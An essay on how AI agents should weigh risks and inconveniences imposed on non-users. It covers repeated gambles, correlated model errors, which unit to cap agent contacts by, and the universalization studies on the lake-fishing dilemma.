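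Another suggestion is that agents act for users and designers jointly, and both share the responsibility. Thoma replies that users and designers would first have to agree on what they were deciding. Caution looks reasonable if they negotiate over one rescue, but not if they negotiate over a hundred. It also seems unfair to blame a designer for many deaths that resulted from respecting users' caution, or to blame a user for a gamble that makes sense only as one of thousands.

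In *Risk imposition by artificial agents*, a seminar talk on the same problem, Thoma questions the objection that it is paternalistic for designers to decide how agents treat risk. She points out that we don't usually call it paternalism when someone stops us from harming others. She allows that imposing a particular attitude to risk might still be paternalistic, but only if the choice belonged to the user, which is the point in dispute. She finds it more promising to argue that companies shouldn't impose one answer where reasonable people disagree. This is a good reason to let a user decide how an agent invests her savings, but it is less persuasive when a pedestrian bears the risk, because he may also have a reasonable attitude to risk, which the user's settings don't reflect.

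The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. Clatterbuck and colleagues quote her example of a carpool driver who finds that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver needs her passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to fix the belts and arrive late. If we extended this principle to non-users, an agent would need their consent for the risky option but not for the cautious one, even if the cautious one took more of their time.

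Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the principle takes losses more seriously than missed opportunities. If an agent never asks shops to hold a kettle because the user might not come, the shops avoid some lost sales but also miss some customers. A defender could reply that shopkeepers have a stronger complaint about being harmed than about not being helped, but the argument would then rest on that claim rather than on the shopkeepers' attitude to risk.

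The gap between users and designers narrows when users often make the same kind of choice, as Thoma concedes in a note. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails. Many people would refuse one toss but accept a hundred. The average gain is $125 a toss (they put it at $250, apparently by mistake), and the chance of losing money over a hundred tosses is about 7 percent. An agent that makes hundreds of small choices for a user puts her in a similar position. This could apply to stock calls, but few users will face more than one fatal accident.

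A reader of Thoma's shorter version of the argument for a general audience asked whether looking at one choice alone gives any answer, since it permits going to either accident. It doesn't by itself. A designer who adopts the user's perspective still has to either let the user choose or set a default for her, perhaps using Buchak's principle.

I think the assumption of independence causes more trouble for Thoma's argument than any of these objections. Suppose all hundred rescue centres run the same model, and a shared flaw in how it directs the teams means that choosing the second accident saves three people at every centre or nobody at any of them. Always choosing the second accident then has a 50 percent chance of saving 300 people and a 50 percent chance of saving none. This is the original gamble with a hundred times as many lives at stake, and repetition does not make it safer. A designer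 therefore has the least reason to take risks when a single model makes all the decisions, which is also when it is most natural to consider those decisions together.

### What to count

Whoever sets a limit on the total has to decide what to add up. Thoma mentions that the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer has asked where one artificial agent ends and another begins. The answer matters a great deal for a per-agent limit, because an operator can often start another copy in seconds. The table compares five possible units.

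| Limit per | How someone could evade it | How it could misfire |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Split one long call into several short ones | Permits any number of short calls to the same shop |
| Agent | Start more copies | Stops one agent from organising an event that needs many emails |
| Operator | Spread the work over several companies | Restricts a large operator's harmless calls while many small operators swamp one shop |
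| Model | Switch models, or slightly modify one | Lets one reckless operator use up the allowance of everyone on the same model |
| Recipient | Use the person's other number or address | Lets trivial calls use up the allowance before an important one |

A limit per model makes sense if the main worry is shared mistakes, but it won't help much if different companies' models make the same mistakes. A limit per operator is easier to enforce, because the operator keeps the records and can be fined.

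For inconvenience, a limit per recipient comes closest to what we care about, since it protects the shopkeeper who would otherwise get fifty calls a day. But as with Sebo's inbox, separate agents can't see how many others have already made contact. Suppose a shop can reasonably take ten calls a day from agents, and 400 people in the town want to know whether it has a popular toy. Their agents could exceed the shop's limit without any of them knowing.

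Each agent could decide at random whether to call, without talking to the others. If each calls with a probability of one in forty, the shop gets ten calls on average. But to choose that probability, the agents need to know that 400 people are interested, and the shop would still get more than ten calls on about four days in ten.

Somebody therefore has to keep a shared count. An operator can count its own agents' contacts, but counting across operators requires a common register, or a phone company that can recognise calls from agents. A register would also affect non-users, because it would record the address of the woman we emailed about schools and how often agents had tried to reach her. Counting at her email provider would be less intrusive, since it already handles her messages, but it would work only if agents identified themselves.

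No provider could do the same for risks. A pedestrian doesn't receive a message each time a car imposes a one-in-ten-million risk on him, and the companies whose cars pass him don't know who he is. A limit per recipient also doesn't cap the total, since agents could send one email to each of ten million people. It would need to be combined with a limit on operators.

### "What if everyone felt free to do this?"

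An agent that can't find out what other agents are doing could still imagine it. People seem to reason this way about some moral questions, according to Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*. In this reasoning, which they call universalization, the question is what would happen if everyone *felt free* to act a certain way. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but everyone is already free to become one and few want to.

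In one experiment, participants read about John, one of twenty vacationers who fish in the same lake. A new hook would let him catch many more fish. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish population collapses. In one version of the story, nobody else wants the hook. In the other, everybody wants it but holds back out of concern for the fish. In both versions, John knows that nobody else will use it, so he would do no harm by using it. Yet 76 percent of participants thought it was acceptable for him to use it when nobody else was interested, and only 44 percent when everybody was.

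In a second experiment, all the neighbours wanted the hook but kept to traditional methods for reasons unrelated to a collapse in the fish population. When widespread use would have destroyed the fish population, 51 percent of participants thought John could use the hook, compared with 93 percent when it would have done no damage. This makes it less likely that participants objected only because they disliked John for taking advantage of his neighbours' restraint.

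Levine and colleagues express the idea as a formula for the probability that someone judges an act acceptable:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(*U*(0) − *U*(*n*)) + β))

- *n* is the number of people who would do it if they felt free to.
- *U*(*n*) measures how well things go if they all do, and *U*(0) how well they go if nobody does.
- τ sets how strongly that difference affects the judgment.
- β sets which way people lean when there is little difference.

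Not everyone reasons like this. When the researchers varied the number of interested people, 55 percent of participants always approved of John using the hook and 18 percent never did. The other 27 percent changed their answers, and their approval fell mostly when the number exceeded what the lake could support. The researchers excluded many participants for failing questions about the story, so the proportions may differ in the general public.

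The test gives another reason, besides reciprocity, why the same email can be acceptable from a person but not from an agent. Few people would take the trouble to find a stranger's address and write to her about schools, so a rule that left everyone free to do so would produce few emails. Far more people are interested in sending one when software does the work, so automation increases *n* in the formula.

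The person who benefits doesn't have to be among those who would suffer. In another version of the story, John runs a tour boat and wants to use a motor oil that would destroy the fish if everyone used it. He doesn't fish, so he would lose nothing, but participants still approved less often when others were interested in using the oil too (42 percent compared with 71 percent). An agent's user is in John's position, since she can fill other people's inboxes without getting any extra email herself.

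But universalization doesn't supply a threshold. Levine and colleagues told participants how many hooks the lake could bear, and the formula takes *U* as given. To apply it to stock calls, we would already need to know how many calls a shop can take before they do real damage. Stock calls may have no sharp point like the collapse of a fish population, because each call takes the same two minutes of the shopkeeper's time. Levine and colleagues use the term "aggregation problems" for cases like littering, where each act adds about the same harm, and they leave open whether people universalize about those. If we also count the ten minutes that each user saves, every call looks beneficial until calls start to crowd out customers, and someone still has to decide how much crowding is acceptable.

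The answer also depends on which rule we imagine everyone following. Levine and colleagues ask how people generalize from John using the hook on 17 July. The rule could be that everybody may use it, or only that everybody named John may. An agent could likewise consider a rule that permits emails to any stranger, or one that permits only emails to this researcher about this result. The narrower rule is nearly always acceptable even if everyone follows it, but 2,150 such rules would together permit 2,150 emails. Even the right rule's effects are hard to predict. *How do People Universalize?* gives the example of a world in which nobody respects queues and each person plans around what they expect everyone else to do.

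Universalization can also forbid more than necessary. If ten people want to use the hook and the lake can support only seven, none of them may use it, because letting everyone feel free to do so would lead to disaster. An agent that reasoned this way would never call the shop with the popular toy, even though the shop could handle ten calls. A cap would allow those ten calls, but someone would have to count them.
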